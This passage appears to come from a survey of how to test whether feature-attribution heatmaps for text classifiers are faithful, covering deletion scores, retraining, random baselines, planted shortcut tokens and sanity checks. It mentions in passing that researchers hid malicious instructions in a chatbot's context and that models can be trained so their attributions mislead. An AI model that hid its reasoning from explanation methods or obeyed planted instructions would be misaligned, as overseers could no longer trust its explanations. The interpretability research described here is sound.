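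Input reduction can leave a function word such as "did" without changing the model's answer, whereas removing function words made these models less accurate. Both results can hold because Adeyemi and colleagues apply the same rule to every question, while input reduction searches each question for words the model can do without. That search may find a shortened version that preserves the model's answer even if the model fails on most other shortened versions.

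## Testing explanations by deleting words and retraining

A heatmap can match the words people mark and still misrepresent the model, so faithfulness needs a separate test. Most such tests delete either the highlighted words or everything else, then measure how the model's confidence changes. Like input reduction, these tests remove words from the input, and they share some of its problems.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

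The two most common scores come from *ERASER*. Let R be the set of words an explanation marks as important, x₋R the text without those words, and x_R the text with only those words. Then

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x₋R)

sufficiency = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x_R).

If the prediction depends on the marked words, removing them should lower the confidence, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should leave the confidence about the same, so low sufficiency is good. The table scores three explanations of the label "negative" for "dull and tedious film", using the invented confidences from earlier sections.

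| Marked words | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, tedious | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| tedious | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| and, film | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Only the first explanation does well on both scores. "Tedious" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because "dull" still supports the label after "tedious" is deleted.

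Attribution methods produce numbers, so someone has to decide how many words count as marked. *ERASER* either takes as many words as people mark on average in the dataset, or uses five cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens) and averages the results:

1 / (|B| + 1) × Σ [f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x₋Rₖ)], summed from k = 0 to |B|,

where |B| is the number of cut-offs and Rₖ contains the words above the k-th one. At k = 0 no words are missing and the term is zero.

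A deletion curve plots the model's confidence as words are deleted one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. A small area under the curve is a good result. For "dull and tedious film", a ranking that starts with "tedious" and "dull" gives 0.95, 0.92 and 0.40 as the first three points, an average of 0.76. A ranking that starts with "and" and "film" gives 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94, an average of 0.95.

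Deleting almost any words can lower a model's confidence, so these scores mean little without a comparison. *ERASER* also scores random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On e-SNLI, comprehensiveness was 0.44 for LIME, 0.18 for gradients, 0.11 for attention and 0.08 for random rankings. Attention did worse than random rankings on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.58 against 0.49).

### Good scores for meaningless fragments

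Many reduced inputs would score very well as explanations on a sufficiency test. When input reduction cut the Tesla question to "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, so "did" has a sufficiency score of −0.13. Lower scores are better, and an explanation that left the confidence unchanged would score zero. Most of the SQuAD questions that Longpre and colleagues reduced with BERT would also get negative scores, although people could answer only about a third of the reduced questions.

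The score correctly describes how the model handles the fragment, but not which words the model uses in the full question. Comprehensiveness would probably give "did" a low score, since deleting it from the full question is unlikely to change the prediction much. But it would also give a low score to "tedious", which most people would accept as a reason.

Negative sufficiency scores are hard to interpret. Kamp and colleagues argue that sufficiency mainly measures the effect of the words outside the explanation, and that it is useful for ranking explanations but vague as an absolute score.

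Because sufficiency is a number, software can search for words that optimize it. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) included a very crude search among the methods they tested. It tries random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. They averaged the scores over explanations that kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, which is two to twelve tokens for a 24-token pair of sentences.

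On SNLI, the random search reached an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for Anchors, 20.0 for LIME and 43.8 for integrated gradients. So for a typical pair, trial and error can find small selections of words on which BERT is at least as confident as on the full text, even though the search does not favour words that make sense together.

### The problem of unfamiliar text

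Critics usually object that deletion tests mix two effects. When a model's confidence falls, it may have lost information it needed, or the shortened text may be unlike anything in its training data. Hase and colleagues credit Sara Hooker and colleagues with the clearest version of this argument but don't find it convincing. They reply that, for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change, and that asking what would have happened if the shortened text had been familiar means asking about a model with different training.

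Their own objection is that people expect a heatmap to reflect what the model learned from its data. On text that the training data never covered, however, the model's output depends partly on accidents such as its random starting values.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. A word's importance score is the drop in the model's confidence when the mask token replaces the word. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment training data, so that data doesn't determine the model's confidence for the token. Suppose two training runs produce models that both classify "boring" as negative with 0.95 confidence. If the first model happens to give the mask token a 0.90 confidence of being negative and the second gives it 0.20, "boring" scores 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second, although both models learned the same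 thing about the word.

Some ways of removing words produce stranger text than others. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on the resulting text. Using the mask token or hiding words from the attention mechanism preserved the most accuracy. Marginalization often reduced accuracy by over 10 percentage points more, even though it is meant to keep the text natural. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how familiar a text is. If BERT fills in half the words of a review, the new review may be fluent but express a different opinion.

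### Tests that favour similar methods

The choice of removal operator also affects which explanation method scores better. Pham and colleagues compared leave-one-out by deletion with input marginalization, which averages over BERT's substitutes. They computed two deletion curves, deleting words for one and replacing each word with BERT's most likely suggestion for the other, and stopped both after removing or replacing 20% of the tokens. The table gives the area under each curve, where lower is better.

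| Dataset | How the test removes words | Leave-one-out | Marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| SST-2 | Replacement by BERT | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.2506 | 0.3912 |
| e-SNLI | Replacement by BERT | 0.3328 | 0.2816 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. If R contains only word i, its comprehensiveness is f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x₋ᵢ), which is that word's leave-one-out score, so no other method can choose a better first word to delete than leave-one-out does. This advantage shrinks as more words are deleted, because the words interact, but on short reviews the test stops after about four words.

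The result undermines the evidence for marginalization. Kim and colleagues had reported that marginalization beat leave-one-out, but they used the BERT-replacement test and didn't include plain deletion among the methods. Pham and colleagues reproduced the original result but found that it reversed under deletion. They argue that sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias in principle.

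Both rows for a dataset can be correct, because leave-one-out better predicts the effect of deleting words and marginalization better predicts the effect of replacing them with likely ones. Neither test can show which method better describes the intact sentence.

### Remove and retrain

One way to avoid unfamiliar text is to train a new model on it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For a text classifier it works as follows:

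1. Compute attributions for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Delete the top-scoring 10% of words, for example, from each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test texts.

Low accuracy is a good result for the attribution method, because it means the deleted words carried information about the label that the new classifier could not get from the remaining words. The new classifier was trained on thousands of shortened texts, so strange grammar is no longer likely to cause its mistakes.

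Pham and colleagues ran the test on SST-2, training five classifiers for each setting. With complete texts, the average accuracy was 92.6%.

| Words deleted | Leave-one-out (%) | Marginalization (%) | Random words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6 | 76.2 | 89.2 |
| 20% | 68.9 | 70.1 | 87.8 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 66.5 | 85.6 |

Both methods are far better than random choice at finding words that predict the label, but they hardly differ from each other. Only the difference at 10% was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The researchers made six comparisons, including three that replaced the words with BERT's suggestions. Six independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about a fifth of the time. These results give no evidence that marginalization is better, but they are too weak to conclude that leave-one-out is better.

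Redundancy can make the results misleading here too. Suppose negative reviews in a dataset usually contain both "dull" and "tedious", and a model relies on "dull". If the test deletes "dull", the new classifier can learn to use "tedious" and stay accurate, which makes a correct attribution look wrong. To address this, Andreas Madsen and others proposed a recursive version of ROAR in 2022. It deletes a small share of the words, retrains, computes new attributions with the retrained model, and then deletes the next share. In the example, "tedious" would move to the top of the ranking in the second round and be deleted too. Input reduction rescores the remaining words after each deletion for the same reason.

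The drawback is that the later attributions come from later models. Even plain ROAR has a version of this problem, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model rather than the one being explained. For the hypothetical classifier that relies on the full stop at the end of negative reviews, a faithful heatmap highlights the full stop. ROAR deletes it from every text, and the new classifier learns from words like "boring" instead. The faithful heatmap fails the test because the new classifier's accuracy stays high.

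ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the highlighted words carry in a dataset, which is not quite the same as how much one model depends on them. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only grade a large set of explanations together. A user can't use it to check whether the explanation of one prediction is faithful.

### Models trained on text with gaps

The alternative is to train the model on texts with missing words before explaining it. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. Each text in a batch appears twice with the same label, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. The tests use the same percentages.

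The extra training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On shortened SNLI texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and made the choice of removal operator almost irrelevant. It also changed the explanation scores. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on gaps |
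|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

The small selections that preserved all of the ordinary model's confidence now reduce confidence by about 15 points. Fragments on SNLI therefore seemed sufficient at least partly because the ordinary model had not been trained on them. The ranking of Anchors and LIME also reversed, so an evaluation of the ordinary model would have favored the other method.

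SNLI was the exception, however. On the four datasets with longer documents, random search had negative sufficiency scores before and after the extra training. These tests always kept the question or claim that accompanied the document, and 5% of a 300-token passage is still 15 tokens, so much more text remained than in a two-word sentence pair. Comprehensiveness, by contrast, fell on all of the datasets, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that both scores are easier to optimize on unfamiliar text, because a search can more readily find a selection that pushes the model's confidence to one extreme or the other.

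The entropy training that Feng and colleagues used teaches a model to be unsure about reduced inputs, while counterfactual training teaches it to guess the label from whatever words are left. If half of the training reviews that shrink to "film" are negative, the model should learn a confidence of about 0.5 for that fragment. If "sleeping" usually comes from a contradictory pair, the model should stay confident when it sees only "sleeping". A shortcut in the data would still produce a strange-looking explanation with a good score, but the score would be justified.

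Other researchers have built the same idea into different stages of training. Madsen and others introduced masked words into fine-tuning in 2024. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies it to pretraining with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. The model learns by restoring masked tokens in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked, so a prompt with a masked word is ordinary input. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

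Madsen and colleagues separate two requirements for a faithful attribution. The test inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on, and the scores must predict how changing the input affects the model's output. Training with masks meets the first requirement but doesn't guarantee the second when several words change at once. For example, the leave-one-out scores of redundant words like "dull" and "tedious" add up to much less than the effect of removing both.

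To use these methods, a developer must either train the model on altered inputs from the start or change it afterwards. F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) fine-tunes an existing model on altered inputs before testing its explanations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that this tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood such inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know whether it is faithful to the model people actually use. The fine-tuning also takes hours for each dataset.

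### Comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and try to cancel out the effect of unnatural text. Their preprint compares the words each explanation selects with random sets of the same number of words. Removing the rest of the text makes every input unnatural in a similar way, so a good explanation should still score better than the random sets.

The method first measures how much of the prediction survives when only the marked words R remain:

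retention = [f(ŷ | x_R) − f(ŷ | ∅)] / [f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | ∅)],

where ∅ is an empty text. A retention of 1 means that the marked words preserve the full confidence, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. The win rate is the share of 50 random word sets that have lower retention than the explanation.

In a worked example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a confidence of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Attention marks "gorgeous" and "seductive" as important. One version of the test deletes the other words. Another version, called retrieval infill, replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words listed as indicating a label.

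| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Confidence in "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Basu and Chakraborty call the explanation faithful under deletion and weakly faithful under infill. But by their own thresholds, any win rate above 60% counts as faithful, so deletion and infill should get the same verdict. The example is also a little small for the method, because five words form only ten different pairs, so 50 random draws must repeat some. Their formula for the p-value, (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51, would give 5/51 = 0.10 for deletion and 17/51 = 0.33 for infill.

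The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The researchers took 500 texts from each of four English datasets and marked the top 20% of tokens, once by attention and once by gradient. This gave 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Under deletion, 18 of them had an average win rate below 50%, which the preprint describes as worse than random.

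Fourteen of those 18 cases used gradient scores. In four sentiment examples from a Llama model, the gradient ranked words such as "a" and "uses" highest, missed the adjectives, and lost to every random set. But nine of the 18 look no better than random, rather than worse. Their win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that the preprint gives for other combinations mostly extend four or five points either way.

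The two versions of the test differed most for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention's win rate was 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under infill, while the gradient's barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. A developer who used only deletion would conclude that both methods work well for this model, but only the gradient works well under infill.

Changes this large were rare. The preprint treats a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and switching between deletion and infill moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that threshold. For Qwen on e-SNLI, the two win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. On the long IMDB reviews, infill mostly produced higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review damages it more than replacing those words does. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the difference as uncertainty. This seems sensible, since "gorgeous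 a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive" and there is no strong reason to prefer infill.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Across five wordings of the SST-2 prompt, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43% to 73%. GPT-2 also labelled only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, which is about chance for three labels. An attribution can be faithful to a model that guesses, but it is hard to say what the important words would be. GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 16% on French reviews and 38% on English reviews machine-translated into French, so the language alone does not explain the low figure.

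The researchers also removed steps from the written reasoning of ten larger models and compared win rates with raw scores like those in *ERASER*. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was good. For one Llama model, the selected steps had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat only 19% of the random selections, because removing almost any steps changed the model's answer. The number of disagreements depends on the thresholds (here 0.5 for raw scores and 55% for win rates), but the Llama example shows why a raw score needs a random baseline. The preprint presents such baselines as new. *ERASER* already reported averages for random rankings, but the win rate adds a comparison for each text.

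### Keeping the same amount of text

Using random sets of equal size also prevents a simpler problem, in which an explanation scores well just by keeping more words. Huang and Chan found a serious case of this in two tests that treat each attribution as a probability. If a word has an attribution of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps it 80% of the time and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. The comprehensiveness test keeps it only 20% of the time. Both tests then measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. A method that gives high scores overall therefore keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, whether or not it ranks the words correctly.

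On IMDB reviews, integrated gradients kept an average of 18 words, a method called value zeroing kept 8, and random attributions kept 80. In the original sufficiency test, where higher is better, random attributions scored 0.132, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089 and value zeroing at 0.032.

The proposed correction raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target π:

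(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π, summed over the m words.

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Both rank the words identically, but the first would keep 1.3 words on average and the second 2. To keep half the words on average (π = 0.5), we take the square root of each of the first method's scores (α = 0.5), which gives the second method's scores. Those already meet the target, so the two methods now get the same result.

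Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve. With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both models they tested. On SST-2, however, most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the words remained. The researchers can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly.

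The paper also introduces a new attribution method, which has the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, this lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions whose scores are several times larger than those of the other datasets and dominate the average. Without BoolQ, the new method drops from first place to fourth. Controlling how much text each method keeps doesn't prevent this, because the problem comes from averaging scores of such different sizes across datasets.

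### Faithfulness and agreement with people

Researchers can use scores for both properties to check whether heatmaps that match human rationales are also more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty did this for individual sentence pairs from e-SNLI, using three models and two attribution methods. For each pair, they calculated the overlap between the top 20% of tokens and the words people had marked, and they correlated this overlap with the win rate. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03.

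With 351 to 493 pairs in each comparison, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but it could have missed a weaker one. Both measurements are noisy for a single pair, which pushes correlations towards zero, and one of the three models, GPT-2, performed at chance on this task. Even so, the result does not support trusting a heatmap more because its words look right.

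It also leaves open whether methods that agree better with people tend to be more faithful overall. Kamp and colleagues report that this was the case in a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues, where attributions agreed better with people than language models' own explanations did and were also more faithful.

The results in *ERASER* suggest the opposite for a different set of methods. The table compares comprehensiveness with average precision against human rationales for three of the paper's seven datasets. Higher is better for both.

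| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Agreement with people | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Long film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| MultiRC | Agreement with people | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| MultiRC | Comprehensiveness | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| e-SNLI | Agreement with people | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
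| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Agreement with people and comprehensiveness rank the methods in the same order on e-SNLI and in opposite orders on the other two datasets. Across all seven datasets, attention agreed best with people on five and had the lowest comprehensiveness on every one. A developer who chose the method with the most sensible-looking heatmaps would usually have chosen attention. LIME's lead in comprehensiveness may be partly due to the bias that Pham and colleagues describe, since LIME also works by removing words. That bias can't explain why gradient scores, which are computed without removing words, also had higher comprehensiveness than attention on every dataset.

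## Testing explanations against features known in advance

In deletion tests, experimenters infer which words a model relies on from how it handles text with words missing. An experimenter who controls the training data can avoid using such damaged text by planting a word that determines the label. If the model learns this rule, the experimenter knows in advance that it relies on the planted word, so a heatmap that leaves that word uncoloured is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

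### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in three datasets with two labels each: short film reviews (SST-2), long ones (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They worked as follows:

1. Choose a rule based on tokens that the dataset doesn't contain, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
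3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the planted tokens, to check that only the model trained on the mixed data knows the rule.
5. Rank the words of these texts with each attribution method.
6. Count how many of the planted tokens come out on top.

They used three kinds of rule:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
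- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first decides the label.

Shortcuts in real data can also consist of several words. Bastings and colleagues cite BERT models that learned to use ratings such as "3 out of 10" in IMDB reviews, where "3" is uninformative on its own. For the two-token rules, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts and left the label unchanged, so that one token was not enough to predict the label.

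In step 4, the models trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the texts correctly, so they had learned the rule. The models trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly, the rate expected by chance, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

The planted label is random, so it matches the review's own opinion about half the time. In those cases, the review's ordinary words support the same label as the token, and the prediction may not depend much on the token, which would weaken this check. Bastings and colleagues also ran the test with planted labels that always contradicted the original ones and got very similar results.

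### Results by method, model and rule

The table shows precision on SST-2, measured as the share of planted tokens that a method ranked first (or in the top two for a pair). A random ranking would score about 0.05 for a single token, since the reviews average 20 tokens.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
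|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient size was nearly perfect for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.87 on every dataset. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. In the toxic comments with an ordered pair, a reader would have to read an average of 13 words to reach both tokens. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. LIME came closest to working everywhere, but its precision fell to 0.59 for BERT on toxic comments with a token in context.

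Success on the single-token rule poorly predicted success on the other rules. For the LSTM on long reviews, gradient × input scored 1.00 when the rule used a single token and 0.35 when the rule also required a context for that token.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, gradient size (the length of the gradient vector) had a precision of nearly 1, but averaging the vector's entries instead lowered it to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another team, which averaged the entries, found planted words in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Integrated gradients for BERT scored 0.71 on the single-token rule with the mask token as its baseline, but 0.29 with zero vectors, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text. Raising the number of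 points along the path from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, but they did not test this explanation. Gradient size can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. In one SST-2 review, "eastwood" scored highest by gradient size but lowest by LIME and gradient × input. A developer could not tell from these heatmaps whether the model associated the actor's name with a sentiment.

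The study covers only LSTMs and BERT, with one training run each, so the methods may rank differently for larger language models. Later work has planted cues in other ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a chatbot's context, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used planted word pairs.

Bastings and colleagues did not test leave-one-out, which an earlier study had included.

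### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) looked for cases in ordinary text where they could predict which words a model should use.

One test uses hybrid documents, made by shuffling the sentences of many texts and joining ten at a time. If a model assigns a hybrid document to the electronics newsgroup, the word that the explanation method scores highest should come from a sentence originally posted there. Unlike the deletion tests, this test leaves every sentence intact.

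The agreement test uses Wikipedia sentences cut off just before the verb, and the model predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the next verb must be singular because of "link", so the method should rank "link" first. An LSTM can predict the verb's number with over 99% accuracy.

The table shows how often each method's top word was right for LSTMs. The last column comes from a separate set of newsgroup posts for which a person had listed the relevant words. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that runs the model on one to six neighbouring words at a time.

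| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Verb agreement | On the person's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out, zero vector | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Gradient size | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

LIMSSE did best on hybrid documents, but on subject-verb agreement it was barely better than always choosing the last word before the verb, which scores 0.66. A stretch of six words before the verb often doesn't include the subject.

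Leave-one-out probably does poorly on hybrid documents because several words can point to the same newsgroup, and the others remain when one is deleted. When Poerner and colleagues deleted seven neighbouring words at a time instead of one, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.77. In the agreement test, where the answer usually depends on a single noun, leave-one-out with zero vectors was among the best methods.

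The last column tests the claim that leave-one-out picks words people consider meaningful. With deletion, its top word was on the person's list 33% of the time for the LSTM, but 80% of the time for a GRU, a similar type of network. Leave-one-out seems at least partly responsible for the low LSTM score, even if the LSTM might have relied on odd words, because LIMSSE's top word for the LSTM was on the list 76% of the time.

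Poerner and colleagues don't regard the person's list as the right answer. One attribution method highlighted the surname "Kolstad", which the person had not listed. But the name appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so it is a useful clue for a model.

Their own two tests also have exceptions. A positive restaurant review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural, although it isn't the subject. They therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the individual scores. A planted token gives a firmer answer, because the experimenter can verify that the model has learned the rule.

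### Scrambling the model

Another test doesn't require knowing which words are right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a heatmap that stays the same after they are randomized can't reflect what the network learned.

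In a second version, the researchers assigned the training labels at random and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. An explanation that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't describe any real relationship between inputs and labels.

They ran both checks on image classifiers. Plain gradients passed because they changed. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights did. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the shape of a bird stayed visible even after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, because both methods multiply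 by the input image.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the checks on text, using integrated gradients on a BERT model trained on SST-2. Scrambling only the top classification layer produced word scores with almost no similarity to the old ones. Each word's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding numbers, which have no visible pattern like the outline of a bird in an image, and the positive and negative parts tend to cancel out. The evidence comes from only a few texts, but it suggests that the failures found with images don't carry over to text. Pham and colleagues found a different problem with marginalization, which gives easily guessed words scores near zero whatever the model's weights.

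Passing the check is weak evidence that a method works, because a formula that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass. Its output would change whenever the weights did. Integrated gradients on BERT pass the check for SST-2, but in tests by Bastings and colleagues they ranked a single planted token first in 29% to 81% of SST-2 reviews, depending on the settings.

Failing the weight check may also be weak evidence against a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the data. In a picture of one digit on a black background, a method has little to highlight except the digit, whether or not the network is trained. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlights the right object for the trained network and gives a clearly different heatmap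 for one with random weights, so it passes the check, as do plain gradients.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The planted tokens in these tests are easy to recognise, and anyone who saw "#0" at the top of a ranking would know something was wrong. But when a model labels a sentence pair a contradiction because of the word "sleeping", the heatmap looks fine, and a developer who doesn't already suspect the word may learn nothing from seeing it highlighted.

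In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training picture of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

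When a picture contained the tag, these models' heatmaps mostly highlighted it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object to colour. A heatmap can't highlight a cue that isn't in the picture, so a developer will see the cue highlighted only if they happen to look at pictures that contain it.

The methods also often highlighted the tag when the researchers added it to pictures for a normal model that didn't use it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the normal model's heatmaps for the dog photos scored between 0.73 and 0.81 against a heatmap that coloured only the tag. A developer who saw these heatmaps might have discarded a sound model.

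The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some received a warning about possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Model with cue, no warning | Model with cue, warning |
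|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for concepts such as "stripes" (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the model with the cue. The heatmap may have raised some doubt, since it lowered the median from 4 to 3, while the median for people who saw no explanation stayed at 4. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the model. The heatmap group's median was again 3, compared with 4 for the group with no explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

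*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a measure that puts different types of explanation on the same scale.

Both papers concern accidental cues. Developers can also deliberately train a model so that its attributions mislead.

### An impossibility theorem

The planted tests show that methods sometimes fail, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some failures are unavoidable for any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

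The problem appears even with a single feature. If the baseline is 0 and the feature's value is 1, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, however the model behaves near 1. The table shows four invented models.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | rises |
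| Q | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | falls |
| R | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | none |
| S | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.00 | rises |

P, Q and R have the same score, but a small increase affects each of them differently. It affects S exactly as it affects P, even though S has a score of zero. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models with many features, since a model may use only one of them.

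In general, for any score and any behaviour near the current input, some model has both. A user who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether the model reacts to the feature. If sensitivity is the chance of detecting a reaction that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where both are worst cases over all the models considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score is no better than guessing.

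Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on survival. Model S shows why near-zero values don't justify that conclusion.

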